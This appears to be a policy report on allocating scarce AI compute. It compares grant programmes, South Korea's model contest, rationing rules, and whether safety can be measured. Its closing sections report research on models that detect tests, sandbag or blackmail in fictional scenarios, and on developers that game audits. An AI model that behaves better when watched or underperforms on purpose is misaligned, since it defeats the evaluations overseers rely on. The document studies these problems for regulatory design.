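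The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 projects in its 2025 competition. It scales requests for conventional processors by review score as well as size, and sets a minimum score. This directs more compute to the projects that reviewers rate highest, but small differences in score, which may be partly luck, also affect how much each team gets.

Scientists can appeal an ACCESS decision within four weeks. But if the formula caused the cut, the appeal may have to wait until the committee's next meeting.

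The American experience comes from fairly mild shortages. In one round in late 2024, ACCESS awarded nearly 1.6 billion hours on conventional processors and more than 4 million GPU hours to 90 large projects. The average project received 90 percent of what it requested, and ACCESS said it had room to award more. In the example, supply covers only 77 percent of what developers can use. With a larger gap and billions of dollars at stake, disputes would probably be more bitter.

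Frontier companies would also be harder to review. ACCESS accepts companies only if they will publish their work, and INCITE tells applicants not to put proprietary information in their proposals. A frontier developer could hardly explain its next training run under those conditions. ACCESS also bars reviewers from judging their own institution, former students or recent collaborators. An agency that applied the same standard to frontier AI might struggle to find enough reviewers, because many people who understand large training runs work for the applicants or used to.

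### South Korea's contest for chips

South Korea has tried need-based allocation with companies. Its Ministry of Science and ICT gives chips to a few teams, evaluates the models they build and stops supporting the teams whose models do worst. The ministry aims to produce Korean foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that other companies can adapt to their own uses.

The ministry chose five teams in August 2025, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It offered them GPUs, data and help recruiting staff, and planned to drop one team every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

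The first evaluation, in January 2026, combined benchmark tests, expert judgement and users' experience. LG scored 90.2 points against a five-team average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The ministry then dropped two teams instead of one, Naver Cloud and NC AI.

The main dispute was over a requirement that models be original. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported that the evaluation did not take Naver's explanation into account. The ministry allowed ten days for objections and announced that it would recruit one more team. The two teams it had just dropped and other companies could apply. The original plan had not included this second chance, according to DigitalToday's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review*. Changing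 a contest while it is under way makes it harder for companies to plan training runs that take months.

Motif Technologies, which the ministry had passed over in August 2025, won the extra place. It had from February to July to build its model, while the other three had from January to June, according to DigitalToday's *Motif Technologies joins Korea's indigenous AI foundation model project*.

On 18 August the ministry announced that it was dropping Motif and keeping the other three. Benchmark tests counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' assessments for 25. Motif did well on a prominent benchmark index but narrowly lost overall, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). This can easily happen with these weights, because a team that does 10 percent better than a rival on the benchmarks gains at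 most 4 points, and it loses slightly more than that if the experts mark it down by 12 percent of their 35 points. None of the points are reserved for safety, although the experts may have considered it.

The same three teams survived in January and August, and another Money Today report (2026) described the second round as an extension of the first. Established teams may have an advantage, since these three had already built one model with government support before Motif joined. But they may also have been better, and one late entrant is too little evidence to tell.

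The contest has an advantage over INCITE's paper applications because after six months evaluators can test a finished model, instead of guessing from a plan whether a team will use its chips well. But a very small difference between two teams' scores hardly justifies giving one of them nothing, unless splitting the chips would leave everyone with too few to train a competitive model.

That may be true in South Korea. The government said it would provide 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to the three remaining teams, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). Even if each team gets 1,000, the total of 3,000 is a tiny fraction of what Anthropic alone uses. Money Today (2026) reported that in August the ministry was considering a major restructuring of the project because of the large gap between Korean models and the world's best. A better way of choosing between the teams would do little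 to close that gap.

### Vouchers in India

The IndiaAI Mission, India's national AI programme, helps users pay for compute from commercial providers. In *Computing Commons*, a report for the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra (2025) give the mission's vouchers as an example of market-based provision. Nagar and Eaves describe the scheme as a marketplace for researchers, students and entrepreneurs that was still at an early stage in August 2025. Checking whether someone belongs to one of those groups takes much less work than reviewing a research plan. But the groups are broad, so eligibility alone cannot determine how many chips a start-up training a large language model should get compared with a student.

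Davies and Vipra see a risk that market-based schemes simply subsidise incumbent companies. That risk is greater in a shortage, when providers can raise prices and keep part of the subsidy. If prices rise by 50 to 70 percent, as they recently have on some renewed contracts in India, a voucher with a fixed cash value buys 33 to 41 percent fewer hours of compute. The provider could still choose which voucher holder to serve first.

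### Compute for safety research

Some organisations reserve compute for AI safety research. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a cluster for this purpose and reports that it has supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers. Those counts show that researchers find the cluster useful, but they are weak evidence of how much the work has reduced risk. A funder could raise the number of papers by favouring projects that need little compute and have predictable results.

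A funder with a cluster dedicated to safety research has to decide what counts as safety research, while a general programme has to decide how much safety should matter alongside scientific merit. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) proposed that, when allocating compute, NAIRR consider how far researchers follow responsible AI practices and ask more of projects that receive more compute.

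Under Heim and Anderljung's proposal, researchers who want a small amount of compute would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would make spot checks. Those who want a large amount would face a longer review and have to follow a government framework for managing AI risks. NAIRR could also require outside audits or red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Heim and Anderljung suggest setting the thresholds as a fraction of the compute used to train the most advanced models, with different thresholds for fields such as protein folding, where the best models need much less compute.

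They use compute as the trigger because it is easy to measure and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A project's stated purpose is a poor trigger, since a tool for discovering drugs can also help design toxic substances.

The proposal's minimum requirements, which rise with compute, would stop careless developers from getting large allocations, but developers would gain nothing by going far beyond them. The proposal would give developers a reason to go further if safety practices also affected who gets scarce compute, but reviewers would then have to compare those practices across projects. Heim and Anderljung do not say how much weight safety practices should have against scientific merit. None of ACCESS's four main review criteria (methods, the research plan, efficient use and fit with the supporting grant) concerns the risks of the resulting AI system. Ranking developers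 by safety would also depend on valid tests.

### Should anyone judge merit?

Judging merit takes a lot of time, mostly from applicants. *What Research Commons Can Learn From UBI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2018 survey in which lead researchers spent 16 percent of their time preparing proposals and another 6.3 percent on administration before an award. These figures cover research funding in general, and a one-page request to ACCESS takes far less effort. But INCITE proposals for 2026 could run to 15 pages, not counting supporting documents, and at least 68 of the 143 failed.

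Reviewers may also favour people who have already succeeded. INCITE asks about the team's qualifications and the publications that came from its previous awards. ACCESS exempts projects with a peer-reviewed grant from a further review of their intellectual merit, and its formula protects those with NSF grants when supply is short. Winning a grant therefore also helps a researcher get compute. This may be fair, since a good record is evidence that someone will use compute well, but it makes it hard for newcomers to build a record of their own. To help them, INCITE sets aside 10 percent of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, and it made 14 such awards for 2026.

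The post also objects, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that knowledge about the best use of a resource is scattered among many people and no central planner can collect it all. It proposes a research commons, a pool of compute, data and models that a defined community of AI safety researchers could use without a panel reviewing their proposals. The post compares the commons to universal basic income because both support everyone in a group instead of judging who deserves help. The author expects broad access to create many users who would defend the commons against budget cuts.

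A commenter on the post objected that, without screening, almost all the resources would go to projects the funder would not approve of. The author accepted much of this and revised the proposal. Each person would get a limited ration, and the commons would also restrict access by type of use, but nobody would judge whether one researcher deserved more than another.

A per-person ration is an equal-shares formula applied to people instead of companies. If a commons had the 1.2 million H100-hours that the NAIRR pilot's AI projects received and 10,000 people were eligible, each would get 120 hours, or five days on a single chip. That is enough for many small experiments on existing models but far too little to train a large one. A researcher with an excellent idea for a bigger experiment could not get more.

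A small ration limits the harm a malicious person can do alone, but some harmful work needs little compute, and people can pool their shares. A thousand people together could run 1,000 H100s for five days, so the commons would have to monitor use or forbid transfers, as ACCESS does between projects.

The author concedes that rationing the amount of compute each person gets does not stop most of it from going to projects unrelated to safety. If one eligible person in ten does useful safety research, nine-tenths of an equally divided supply goes elsewhere. Restricting access by type of use would help only if someone checked the type, and many projects could claim to be safety work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more profitable. A reviewer who decides whether such a project belongs in a safety commons is still judging its merit.

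For small amounts of compute, a commons would differ little in practice from an existing programme. ACCESS already grants its smallest allocations, which have a fixed limit, based on an abstract and a quick check. But it excludes people without an institution, including retired and self-employed researchers, who are among those the author hopes to reach. A commons could admit them with little risk, because a failed project would waste only its ration of 120 hours. A frontier developer asking for 20,000 chips could waste that much in less than a minute, so the case for reviewing its plans is much stronger.

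## What each rule rewards, and when checking claims is worth the cost

Need-based programmes review applications partly because applicants have reason to overstate what they need. Chip makers and cloud companies usually have less information about need. They receive a customer's order and decide how much of it to fill. How a seller divides its supply largely determines whether it can believe the order.

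### Inflated orders

A supplier with 100 thousand chips might fill the same percentage of every order. If developers A, B and C honestly order the 60, 50 and 20 thousand chips they can use, they get 46.2, 38.5 and 15.4 thousand. If A orders 120 thousand and the others still order honestly, they get 63.2, 26.3 and 10.5 thousand. A then has 3.2 thousand more chips than it can use, and B and C together get 17 thousand fewer than before.

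A could get 60 thousand by ordering 105 thousand. But B could then order 125 thousand to raise its own quota to 50 thousand, which would cut A's to 42 thousand, and A would have to order 217.5 thousand to get back to 60 thousand. This escalation has no natural end, because demand exceeds supply, so at least one developer is always short and can always gain by ordering more.

Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, studied this problem for retailers that buy from one supplier. They found that proportional cuts may leave no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of orders where no buyer would gain by changing only its own. In that case a buyer can justify any order above its real need, however large, and a buyer with a high need may get less than one with a low need. The same can happen under a linear rule, which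 takes the same number of units off every order. Under that rule, honest orders would give A, B and C 50, 40 and 10 thousand chips, but A could get its full 60 thousand by ordering 75 thousand.

Buyers who inflate their orders risk having to pay for chips they don't want, because the supplier will fill those orders if supply turns out to be larger than expected. The risk is smaller when a shortage looks likely to last, or when buyers can rent out chips they don't need, as some AI start-ups now do.

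*Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) found that a supplier may build more capacity under a rule that buyers can manipulate by inflating their orders than under a rule that produces honest orders. Even then, its capacity will look much too small next to the orders it receives, which is another reason to distrust the length of the queue for AI chips.

### The uniform rule

A uniform rule removes much of the reason to inflate. Everyone gets what they ask for up to a common ceiling, and the rationer sets the ceiling so that the supply is just used up. If developer i asks for xᵢ and the ceiling is λ, its quota is

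qᵢ = min(xᵢ, λ)

where λ is set so that the quotas add up to the supply. An equal split would give each of the three developers 33.3 thousand chips. C can use only 20 thousand, so A and B share the 13.3 thousand it leaves. The ceiling is therefore 40 thousand, and the quotas are 40, 40 and 20 thousand.

A still gets 40 thousand if it asks for 120 thousand, because a larger request doesn't raise the ceiling. If A asks for less than 40 thousand, it gets less. C could get more chips by exaggerating, but it couldn't use the extra ones. Lariviere and Cachon found that this rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which every buyer orders what it wants.

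Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that the uniform rule is the only one with three properties:

- It is strategy-proof, so nobody can do better by misstating how much they want, whatever the others say.
- It is efficient, so no other division would make one claimant better off without making another worse off.
- It is anonymous, so a quota depends on the requests and not on who makes them.

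The theorem assumes that each claimant has single-peaked preferences, meaning that it has an ideal amount and becomes worse off as its quota moves further above or below it. Sprumont's proof covered continuous single-peaked preferences, and Weymark (1999), in *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible*, showed that the result also holds without continuity.

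AI developers may not have single-peaked preferences. If C can resell chips at a profit, it will ask for at least 33.3 thousand, use 20 thousand and sell the rest. A developer that can always find a use for another chip will also ask for as many as it can. If all three do this, the uniform rule gives the same result as equal shares. Charging for chips helps, because a developer that pays the market price will want only a limited number. But if the rationer charges less than the market price, it also has to stop developers from reselling.

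Because the rule is anonymous, a developer can also gain by splitting up. If A splits into two companies that each ask for 30 thousand chips, the ceiling falls to 26.7 thousand, and the two companies together get 53.3 thousand, up from 40 thousand.

Lariviere and Cachon found that no rule can both make buyers order honestly and maximise their total profits. To maximise profits, the supplier would have to send more chips to whoever gained most from them, and buyers would then have a reason to exaggerate their gains. The uniform rule treats A and B alike even if another 10,000 chips would let A finish an important safety project and B would use them for routine work.

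### What formulas reward

A formula that ignores requests gives developers no reason to inflate them. But they may be able to change whatever the rationer counts. These are some of the ways A could raise its quota under the four formulas from the earlier comparison, if B and C did nothing in response:

| What the rationer counts | What A does | A's quota before (thousand) | A's quota after (thousand) |
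|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (equal shares) | Splits into three companies | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Employees | Buys a retailer with 10,000 staff | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Existing chips | Buys 5,000 chips from C | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| Chips kept busy last year | Keeps 90 percent of its chips busy instead of 60 percent | 60.9 | 70.0 |

Splitting into several companies is probably the cheapest of these because registering a company costs almost nothing compared with thousands of chips. A rationer could treat all companies under common control as one developer, but it would then have to decide what counts as control when, for instance, Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic.

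Under a strictly proportional formula, two developers that merge get the sum of their old quotas, so they gain only if one of them had more chips than it could use. Buying a company that was not already in the scheme does raise the buyer's quota, as the retailer example in the table shows. Counting only employees who work on AI would prevent this, but companies would then relabel other jobs as AI work.

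Grandfathering by existing chips rewards buying early. In the example, the new supply equals the existing stock, so each old chip held on the reference date entitles its owner to one new chip. Developers would bid up the price of old chips before that date. A government that spent a year publicly debating a cap would probably set off a rush to buy, unless it chose a reference date that had already passed.

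Under the formula based on past use, A has to use another 30 percent of its existing chips to gain 9,100 new ones, but the work doesn't have to be useful.

Car makers have long used a similar formula called "turn-and-earn", under which a dealer that sells more cars now gets more of the popular models later. *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) models one supplier and two dealers that do not compete for customers. Demand is low in the first period and may exceed supply in the second. The dealer that sells more in the first period gets a larger guaranteed share in the second.

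Both dealers respond by selling more than they would like when demand is low. With one set of values from the paper, each dealer would ideally sell 0.085 units in the first period but sells 0.125, 47 percent more. Neither gains an advantage, because both do the same and so keep the equal shares they would have had anyway.

This can still help overall when supply is mildly tight, because the extra sales use capacity that would otherwise sit idle. When supply is very tight, the supplier would have sold everything anyway, and dealers lose money by selling cars they should have kept until demand was higher. The researchers also let the supplier choose its price and capacity in 36 numerical scenarios. Total profits fell in only three, and dealers gained in four because the supplier built more or charged less.

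Developers cannot store unused computing time, so this part of the model fits compute poorly. In a severe shortage, most developers probably have enough useful work to keep their chips busy, and a formula based on past use would change little. The risk of waste is greater when demand falls, because developers would then pay for electricity to run worthless jobs to protect their share in case the shortage returned.

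A small developer may never catch up, because it cannot use chips it doesn't have. One Dodge dealer in Kellogg, Idaho, a town of 3,000 people, sold 4,000 trucks a year, while a dealer in Boise, a much larger city, received about 720 vehicles. The Kellogg dealer priced aggressively and attracted customers from far away, so it may have deserved its share. But Cachon and Lariviere ask whether the Boise dealer could have increased its share without more vehicles to sell. Some car makers favour new dealers for this reason.

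Other companies base allocations on something they want dealers to improve. Mercedes allocated a new sport utility vehicle partly by how much each dealer had invested in its premises, and many companies were considering using customer-satisfaction scores. Rationing compute by safety-relevant capability would follow the same logic. Developers would still compete for larger shares, but the competition could be useful if they could raise their quotas by improving security but not by faking it.

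### When a check is worth its cost

A need-based rationer can also investigate what developers claim. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out when an investigation is worthwhile in a simple case. A rationer has one indivisible good, such as a block of chips for a single large training run. Every claimant wants it and knows how much the rationer would benefit from giving it to them. The rationer knows only how likely each value is, but it can pay a fixed cost to learn one claimant's true value. It cannot charge for the good.

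The best rule has a default recipient and a threshold. If nobody else's claim exceeds the threshold, the default recipient gets the good without a check. Otherwise, the rationer checks whoever made the highest claim, who may be the default recipient, and awards the good if the claim is true. If checking costs differ, the rationer subtracts them before comparing claims. Nobody can gain by lying, because a rival gets the good only after passing a check, and so does the default recipient once a rival's claim has exceeded the threshold.

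Suppose that A is the default recipient and B is the only rival. Each is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, and a check costs 5. Giving the good to A unchecked produces an average value of 50. Checking the higher claim produces the larger of the two values, minus 5. If a is A's unknown value and t is the claim by B at which the rationer does equally well either way, then

50 = E[max(a, t)] − 5

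where E means the average over all the values A might have. With these values, E[max(a, t)] is 50 + t²/200. So t² is 1,000 and t is about 31.6.

A check makes sense even when B claims only 32, well below A's average of 50, because the rationer can still choose A. If A's value is higher than 32, A makes the higher claim and gets the good after a check. If A's value is lower, the rationer avoids wasting the good on A.

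In this example, the best rule produces an average of 62.7 after subtracting the cost of checking, compared with 61.7 for always checking the highest claim and 50 for never checking. A rationer that knew everything without checking would get 66.7. When the cost of checking is this low, most of the benefit comes from being willing to check, and choosing carefully when to do so adds little.

The threshold in the example is the square root of 200 times the checking cost. At a cost of 20, the rationer checks only if B claims more than 63.2. At a cost of 50, the rationer should never check and can do no better than a fixed choice, because even if B is worth 100, only 50 is left after the checking cost, and A is worth 50 on average.

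For frontier AI, the value lost to delay could exceed the cost of reviewers. If chips intended for one year of use sat idle during a five-month review, the rationer would lose about 42 percent of their value. For a claimant of average value, the loss would be about 21 points, and treating it as fixed would raise the threshold to about 65. The rationer can avoid most of this loss by reviewing claims before the chips arrive, as INCITE does with supercomputer time.

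In the model, all else equal, the best default recipient is the claimant that is most expensive to check, because the rationer checks the default recipient least often. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this gives claimants a reason to make themselves harder to check. In the example with A and B, the default recipient gets the good 55 percent of the time and its rival 45 percent. A developer could gain that advantage by keeping poor records or hiding how it tests its AI models, which is a worry for safety. A rationer should refuse to reward this, even if that means checking more often than is optimal in the model.

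The rationer could do so by keeping the compute unless a developer makes a strong enough case. Ben-Porath and colleagues' model allows for this when the good is valuable to the rationer. If withholding the compute were worth 40, perhaps because it delayed a dangerous system, a developer would have to claim a value above 45 and pass a check that costs 5, so no developer would receive the compute by default.

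Fining claimants who lie reduces the number of checks needed. In a version of the model where every claimant values the good equally, a fine equal to the good's value halves that number. A regulator may struggle to set fines that high for a quota worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies an allocator who can check claims only after making the award and can impose only a limited penalty for false ones. If there are many claimants, the best rule shortlists all those above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks a winner from the shortlist at random. If there are few, the highest claim wins, but the rule limits how high or low claims can go. The lottery would suit small research allocations, while frontier developers are closer to the case with few claimants.

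All this assumes that a check finds the truth. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that their rule still works approximately if checks are slightly inaccurate. If checks reveal nothing, the rationer should choose whoever looks best on average. The cases in between, which probably include AI safety tests, are more complicated. The rationer also needs to know how likely each value is before anyone makes a claim. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Kocyigit, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem for a rationer unsure of those probabilities, as a new AI regulator would be.

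Compute is also divisible, unlike the good in this model, so the result applies most directly to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether South Korea should keep supporting a team. It is only a rough guide to dividing 100,000 chips among three developers.

### When competition costs too much

A rationer can let developers show how much they value compute by spending money and effort to win it, instead of investigating their claims. Developers might write long proposals, hire lobbyists or build demonstrations. At the October average of $2.74 an hour, renting 10,000 H100s for a year costs about $240 million. A quota to rent them at half that price would be worth $120 million, so several companies might each spend tens of millions trying to win it.

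Ben-Porath and colleagues contrast their model with work by Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), Condorelli (2012), and Chakravarty and Kaplan (2013), in which claimants can signal their value by wasting resources. The waste helps the rationer find the right recipient, but the rationer may do better to accept a worse choice of recipient if that reduces the waste.

The balance depends on how much the claimants differ. In the standard model of such a contest, total spending averages the second-highest value, because the winner must outspend its closest rival. If three developers have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the highest averages 75 and the second-highest 50. The contest therefore leaves a net benefit of 25, while choosing at random yields 50 with no wasted spending. With ten developers, the contest's net benefit falls to about 9.

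A contest does better than random choice when a few claimants are far more valuable than the rest. Suppose that each of three developers has a 90 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 10 percent chance of being worth 100. Choosing at random produces an average of 10.9. A contest produces about 24 after subtracting what the developers spend competing, because it usually finds the exceptional developer when there is one, and that developer often has no close rival and so spends little. The two methods do equally well when values follow an exponential distribution. A contest does better if very high values are more common than that, and random choice does better if they are rarer.

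For AI, this means that if the leading developers would all do safety work of similar value, a contest among them would mostly waste money. A lottery would be better, or equal shares if smaller amounts of compute were still useful. A contest makes more sense if one team knows it might make a breakthrough that the others could not.

This comparison assumes that the spending does nothing except win compute. That is roughly true of lobbying, but not of security improvements made to win a larger quota. The comparison also assumes that whatever benefits the developer benefits society equally. A company that expects large profits from a risky model could outspend everyone else and win the most compute, even if society would benefit more from another developer having it.

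### Equal rations or prices

Whoever allocates compute could also sell it to the highest bidders. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?*, compared prices with crude rationing. In his model, prices are better at reaching those with the greatest need when needs vary widely or incomes are fairly equal, while rationing is better when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal.

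A bid reflects both need and wealth. If everyone is about equally rich, the highest bidder probably has the greatest need. If everyone's needs are about the same, bids differ mostly because of wealth, so selling to the highest bidder favors the rich for no benefit. An equal ration ignores differences in need, which matters little when they are small.

Weitzman's conditions mostly favour prices among frontier developers. Their needs vary a lot, and the largest can all raise huge sums, even if they are not equally rich. University researchers have so much less money that pricing compute would leave many of them with none. Rations make more sense for them, particularly for small experiments that need similar amounts of compute. A government could therefore set aside some compute for equal research rations and let companies bid for the rest.

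A developer's bid for compute reflects what it expects to earn, which may have little to do with how much safety the compute would add. A company that ignores the harm its model might do to others can bid more than a careful competitor with the same money. Equal rations don't favour either company.

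## Whether safety-relevant capability can be measured well enough to allocate by it

Anyone who wants to allocate more compute to safer developers needs evidence of which developers are safer, and that evidence may be unreliable even after someone has checked it.

### What a developer could show

A developer could offer at least five kinds of evidence. One is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a planned activity keeps risk below a stated level.

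| Evidence | Who could check it, and how | How a developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage of models | Security firms or a government agency try to break in | Steer testers towards well-defended systems and away from weak ones |
| Good testing | Auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests | Submit an unusually well-behaved version, or train the model on the tests |
| Incident handling | Auditors read incident records and interview staff | Leave incidents out of the records or call them minor |
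| Results in safety research | Other researchers repeat the experiments | Relabel work that mainly makes models more capable |
| A safety case | Independent experts look for gaps and check the evidence | Leave out unfavourable results |

Security is probably the hardest of these to fake, because testers either get in or they don't. But a failed break-in doesn't show that a better attacker would fail too. Incident handling is awkward to reward because developers that look harder for incidents find more of them, so a quota that fell with each reported incident would encourage developers to stop looking. A safety case relies on the other kinds of evidence, so it has their weaknesses too.

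How much a rationer can trust any of this depends on how much access auditors have to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system, with limited internal information. At the second, they spend months or longer examining several systems, reading internal documents and interviewing staff. Audits at these levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The third and fourth levels address deception through years of deep access and continuous verification, but neither was feasible when the paper came out in January. Because quotas are so valuable, developers would have a strong reason to attempt deception, which today's audits are worst at catching.

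An audit can also be accurate about what it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe developers that run many models at once and may show auditors only the best-behaved one, and companies that protect their public service well but leave their stored models exposed. A quota based on an audit might last a year, but a change to a model's tools or filters can make the findings misleading within days or weeks. Auditors may also lack independence. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients, and auditors of frontier AI would have only a few large clients. The body rationing compute could reduce this problem by paying the auditors itself.

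The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, already publishes safety grades for AI developers twice a year. In July, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public data and information from the companies, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Min (2026) reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The three companies with an F had not answered the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect missing information. Mistral objected that the framework did not suit its open models, which users can download and modify.

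On the usual American scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 points, a C 2.0 and an F nothing. If quotas were proportional to these points, Anthropic's C+ would give it 15 percent more compute than OpenAI's C, and the three companies with an F would get none. The grades are probably not precise enough to justify the 15 percent difference.

### Safety scores and general capability

A safety test may partly measure how capable a model is, though its results look more objective than experts' grades. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this with 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on 12 capability tests into a single score, using the weighted average that best separated the models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between each safety test and the capability score, which is 1 if both rank the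 models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They also calculated each safety test's rank correlation with the compute used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it.

| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
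| Knowing everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Resisting prompts people wrote to get round refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability or training compute. A company could raise its scores on these tests by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. If quotas were based on such scores, the developer with the most capable model would get the most compute, whether or not it was the safest.

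Their models are now old, and many were small. Later studies find a weaker and less consistent overlap. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model's language ability was higher, with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed average differences between models and between languages.

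In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured models' knowledge with a combined score from two tests. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). With 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16, but the uncertainty was large enough that the two results may not differ. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 tests, also reports preliminary signs that more capable models can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own.

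So whoever rations compute could avoid much of the overlap by choosing tests carefully, but that choice would then determine who got the compute. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B ranked first at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising that harmless records were harmless. The first result may partly reflect the model's limited ability, because the test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

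Averaging several tests doesn't solve this. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a widely used set of safety tests, and found that even one of its components, HarmBench, measures several different tendencies. Of the 398 HarmBench items used, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that failed every chemical and biological item and passed all the others would score 86 percent, well above the average of 67 percent.

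The metric that developers are closest to sharing is log-perplexity, which measures capability by how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI has proposed that developers publish it. According to the newsletter thezvi, Microsoft has published a figure that can be compared with OpenAI's, but only because it used the same test text and method of splitting text into units. OpenAI wants the metric to inform shared safety standards and the pacing of AI development. It could help set a cap, but quotas that rewarded a good score would favour the most capable developers.

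### How a lead can grow

If compute raises scores and scores bring compute, a small lead can become a large one. Suppose developers D and E have safety scores of 60 and 40, and quotas follow scores. D gets 60 percent of the compute and E gets 40 percent. Suppose also that each score then grows by its owner's share, so D's rises by 60 percent and E's by 40 percent. If s is a developer's score and q its share, the next score is

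s × (1 + q)

| Allocation rounds completed | D's score | E's score | D's share | E's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 96 | 56 | 63% | 37% |
| 2 | 157 | 77 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 800 | 160 | 83% | 17% |

The gap between the scores doubles every round, while their total less than doubles, so D's share keeps rising.

This result assumes that growth compounds. If D instead gained 60 points and E 40, the scores would be 120 and 80, and the shares would stay at 60 and 40 percent. It also assumes that scores have no maximum. If they were capped at 100, D would reach the limit in the second round and E in the third, and they would then get equal quotas. The result depends on the allocation rule too, because with equal quotas both scores would grow by 50 percent and the ratio between them would not change.

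The most important assumption is that more compute produces a higher score. That is plausible for tests like the first three in Ren and colleagues' results, where the correlation with training compute is about 0.8. It is less plausible for secure storage, which depends more on staff and procedures than on chips.

Growing concentration would be good if D really were safer and used its compute to become even safer. But if the first scores were wrong or mostly measured capability, the rule would magnify the error every round.

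### Models and developers that game tests

A model that can detect a test may behave better during it than in real use. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear less dangerous than it is. Either behavior could get its developer more compute, even if the developer did nothing dishonest.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

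The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test change their behaviour in response. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. They also cite researchers who changed a model's behaviour on safety tests by weakening its internal signals of test awareness. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. According to a headline credited to The Decoder on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

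*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. That was sensible for an evaluator, but a body rationing compute would still have to set a quota. If it ignored missing results, developers would benefit when their models' behavior made tests unreliable. If it counted missing results as failures, developers might train models to stop mentioning tests, which would hide the problem.

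Auditors can make tests more like ordinary work, keep them private and compare the results with records of real use. If they have access to a model's internals, they can also suppress its awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes. Brundage and colleagues include checks for sandbagging in their second level of assurance, along with statistical checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. None of this is certain to work, and much of it requires access that most evaluators don't have.

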